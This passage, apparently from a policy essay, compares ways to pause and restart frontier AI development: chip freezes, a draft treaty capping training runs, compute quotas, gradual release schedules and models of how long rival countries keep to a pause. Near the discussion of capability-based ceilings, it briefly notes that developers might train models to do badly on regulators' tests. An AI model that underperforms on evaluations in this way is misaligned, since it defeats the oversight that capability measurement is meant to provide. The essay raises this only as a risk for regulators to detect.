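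In *How to pace the US frontier*, published a few weeks after Davidson's essay, the AI Futures Project says it proposed compute destruction because unused compute is dangerous. The article does not address Davidson's doubt that a government would carry out the threat. The project does not treat its plan as safe, either. Rodriguez and Cox report that it puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

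### Freezing chips and improving software slowly

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have no stockpile to use.

In Gan's model, freezing compute during a five-year pause would keep the takeoff at 18 months instead of one month, if compute started growing again when the pause ended. If compute stayed frozen during the takeoff too, we calculate that the takeoff would last about 32 months.

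A freeze on chips with no limit on research would delay the final level by only about 14 months, so governments would need a separate way to slow software progress. Software is harder to control than hardware because people can copy it. A discovery in a legal laboratory could leak to a secret project, which might need only a small number of chips to use it.

Davidson suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only with a great deal of compute. Developers could also design their software and chips to suit each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other machines. None of these measures would stop a government that ran both a legal laboratory and a secret one.

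The other drawback is that developers would probably have to rely on neuralese earlier. Davidson replies that they will eventually have to learn to make systems that use it safe. Under Plan A, they would have help from very capable AI whose reasoning people can read. Their AI assistants would be weaker under a hardware freeze, but developers would have less reason to fear a sudden race.

He is not sure which approach is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't either. He favours starting with a freeze mainly because it is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be too dangerous, governments can allow more chips, but if they have built a huge stock of chips and then find that they cannot monitor it, they have to persuade people to destroy something very valuable. This is a good argument, but a freeze would be hard to reverse quickly after ten years without new factories, because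 chipmakers would have lost staff and suppliers, as the American atmospheric nuclear testing programme did.

The idea has some support among people close to Plan A. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant proposed a similar "Plan A*", which would restrict the supply of compute while algorithms kept improving, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant called it one of about five plans that could compete with the published version. One of the scenario's authors also wrote that Plan S, the scenario's alternative of a much longer halt, "might even be better than Plan A".

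### Stopping both large training runs and research

A third approach restricts both large training runs and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

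One way to limit the overhang would be to bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate, they would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

Research is limited because better algorithms would undermine these numbers. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ today after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could finish it in less than three weeks. A single invention could also cut the requirement suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced it about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

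They therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification, while allowing specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Such a ban would greatly reduce the algorithmic overhang. It would also restrict what scientists may study and discuss, which the AI Futures Project fears would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

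The draft does less to limit the hardware overhang. Existing chips could keep running existing models, and companies could still make new chips, which inspectors would track. Scher and colleagues accept that this would let a country break out quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and factories. They chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a breakout.

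Catch-up would recover little of the time lost to such a long halt. The restrictions would end only after years of success in alignment research and once governments had strong controls on misuse, which could take decades. In Gan's model, catch-up recovers at most 18 months, less than 8 per cent of a 20-year delay, even if developers resume at full speed. On the upper-bound count used earlier, about 1.2 billion people would die during those 20 years, and catch-up could save at most 93 million. Under the draft, a cautious, globally monitored project would follow the halt, so the actual recovery might be close to zero.

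The case for this design therefore depends on the danger it prevents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up beneficial AI, but argue that racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

### Keeping chips busy with customers

A government acting alone could reserve most compute for customers. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring AI companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, since regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. If a company used its safety allocation to improve its models, its competitors could then copy the improvements.

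Such a rule is less disruptive than leaving chips idle, because companies go on earning revenue and people get more use out of existing models. But the revenue also gives companies a reason to keep buying chips, and once the rule ends they can switch those chips from serving customers to training new models.

Suppose a rule limits Gan's laboratory to spending 5 per cent of its compute on capability research for the first year of the takeoff, after which it returns to its usual 50 per cent. Its research compute rises tenfold on the day the rule ends, and its research becomes 3.2 times as fast. We calculate that the final level arrives 3.7 months late, compared with 5.2 months after a full pause of the same length.

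Customers would lose much of their service in such a switch, and their contracts might slow it. Physical changes to data centres could be a stronger barrier. The AI Futures Project recommends preparing equipment that would restrict a data centre to running models. The recommendation is for international agreements, but the same equipment could keep companies from switching back to training overnight. The project considers the threat of compute destruction less important for domestic rules because it expects a pause by the United States alone to last a year at most.

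### Letting the chips back into use gradually

A pause does not have to end with every chip returning to research. Gan calls the clearest alternative a replay. After a year's wait the laboratory has four times as much compute, so it can do the same amount of capability research with one eighth of the total instead of one half. In general, the share it needs after a wait of τ months is

x = x₀ × e^(−Gτ)

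where x₀ is the usual share and G is the growth rate of compute. If the laboratory keeps to this lower share, it reaches every capability level exactly a year late. The takeoff again lasts 18 months, and seven eighths of the compute is free for safety research or customers. If compute had grown at only 0.65 of its usual rate during the year, the share needed would be about one fifth.

Governments could also choose something between a replay and a full-speed restart. The table shows the results in Gan's model after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff with full compute growth. We calculated the intermediate cases ourselves. The upper half of the capability scale matters most, because three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario lies there.

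| Share of compute for capability research after the pause | Residual delay at the final level (months) | Time in the upper half of the scale (days) | Deaths during the delay, upper bound (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half throughout | 5.2 | 64 | 27 |
| One eighth for 6 months, one quarter for 6, then one half | 8.4 | 53 | 43 |
| One quarter throughout | 8.4 | 77 | 43 |
| One half for 6 months, one quarter for 6, then one eighth | 7.4 | 96 | 38 |
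| One eighth throughout (replay) | 12.0 | 89 | 62 |

A limit that rises on a fixed schedule makes the most dangerous stretch shorter here than an abrupt restart does. The laboratory is still at a fairly low level when the limit is tight. By the time it reaches the upper half, it can use half of its compute, and its chips have had longer to accumulate. The opposite schedule, with a limit that falls over time, lets the laboratory catch up while its models are weak and then slows it down, so the final level arrives a month earlier and researchers get 43 more days in the upper half.

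That schedule would be hard to enforce, since the limit would tighten just as developers approached the most valuable systems. A rule that responds to capability, such as Plan A's moving ceiling, might be easier to defend. The two countries could raise that ceiling more slowly as the danger grew. However, regulators would need to measure capability reliably, and companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

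The project also proposes letting companies use an AI model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule has little effect. During a burst of catch-up, the older model would be much worse than the newest, and the rule would slow research sharply.

### What customers give up

A slower release means customers wait longer for better models. Gan measures this loss in a version of the replay that begins with a period when all compute goes to safety research and customers get none. The monthly value of AI services is proportional to the square root of the compute serving customers multiplied by the quality of the model, so four times the compute doubles the value. Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff.

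| Use of compute | Value lost over two years | Value lost over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then a replay with all spare compute for safety | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research, then a replay with the usual 5% for safety | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a replay with 40% for safety | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

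The probability at full speed is 75 per cent. The probabilities in the table assume that safety research is as productive as in Gan's basic scenario. In the safest case, customers receive nothing for 30 months. The last row shows the cheapest replay that keeps the monthly risk below Gan's ceiling. The replay in the middle row exceeds that ceiling near the end.

The five-year losses look small because the calculation assumes that compute continues to quadruple every year. Services at full speed are then worth 13.65 times as much over five years as over two, so the early losses are small relative to the total. If compute grew more slowly, as seems likely over five years, the early losses would make up a larger share. The calculation also does not distinguish between losing a convenience and losing a cure.

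Compute used for safety research or held back in a gradual release does not help developers catch up. After a 12-month pause, choosing the replay over a full-speed restart adds 6.8 months of delay, which means up to 35 million deaths. In return, the takeoff is no faster than it would have been without the pause, and safety researchers have far more compute. By the comparison in the previous section, the replay is worthwhile if the full-speed risk is above roughly 10 per cent.

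### How long rivals would keep to a pause

A slow release is possible only if the pause holds until its planned end. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two rival countries would keep preferring a shared pause to a race. The follower begins six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. It initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

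During a shared pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap in capability stays the same. But both countries' compute keeps growing, so a secret project that the follower starts later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster. That leaves the leader less time to discover the project and respond.

Gan then works out how much monitoring each country needs and how much it is willing to pay for. More monitoring raises the chance of discovering a cheater in time. In the example, a country values a shared pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If w is the response time in months and m is the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret project, cheating does not pay as long as

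m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383/w

Each country values the pause at 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring at rate m reduces that value by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The two limits are equal when the response time is 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
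| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | No |

The agreement holds until month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

Deterrence in this example is quite weak, because monitoring at the start has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Countries that wanted more protection would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

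The date depends heavily on the inputs, as Gan's variations show. The values are illustrative, and the leader's own secret project always takes 12 months to succeed. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though the leader still finishes the takeoff first in the simulation.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
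| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| The leader's secret project also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Both countries then have more to lose from a race and will pay for more monitoring. An agreement could also require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart.

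Slower growth in compute would help too. If the two countries held it to half the usual rate, we calculate that the follower's catch-up time would not fall to 6.9 months until about month 38, after the end of the three-year pause in Gan's example. If they froze compute, the catch-up time would not change. This supports Davidson's approach, provided that governments can also keep better software out of secret projects.

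The response in Gan's model is also easier to believe than compute destruction. A country that discovers cheating resumes its own development, which it values at 1.0, compared with 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances. It does not have to sacrifice its own data centres to punish the cheater. But resuming development starts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, with all the chips that have accumulated since the agreement began.

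Gan's result is less discouraging for Plan A, because Plan A's compute grows much more slowly during the pause than Gan assumes. In Gan's example, the compute stock grows about ninefold in 18.9 months. At roughly 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Davidson uses for Plan A in the late 2030s, the same growth takes 4.7 years, nearly the whole planned pause. However, Plan A also brings China close to the United States in compute and algorithms, and Gan finds that an agreement between equals can hold only until month 12.4, even if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to win. At Plan A's growth rate, that point comes after about three years, in 2038.
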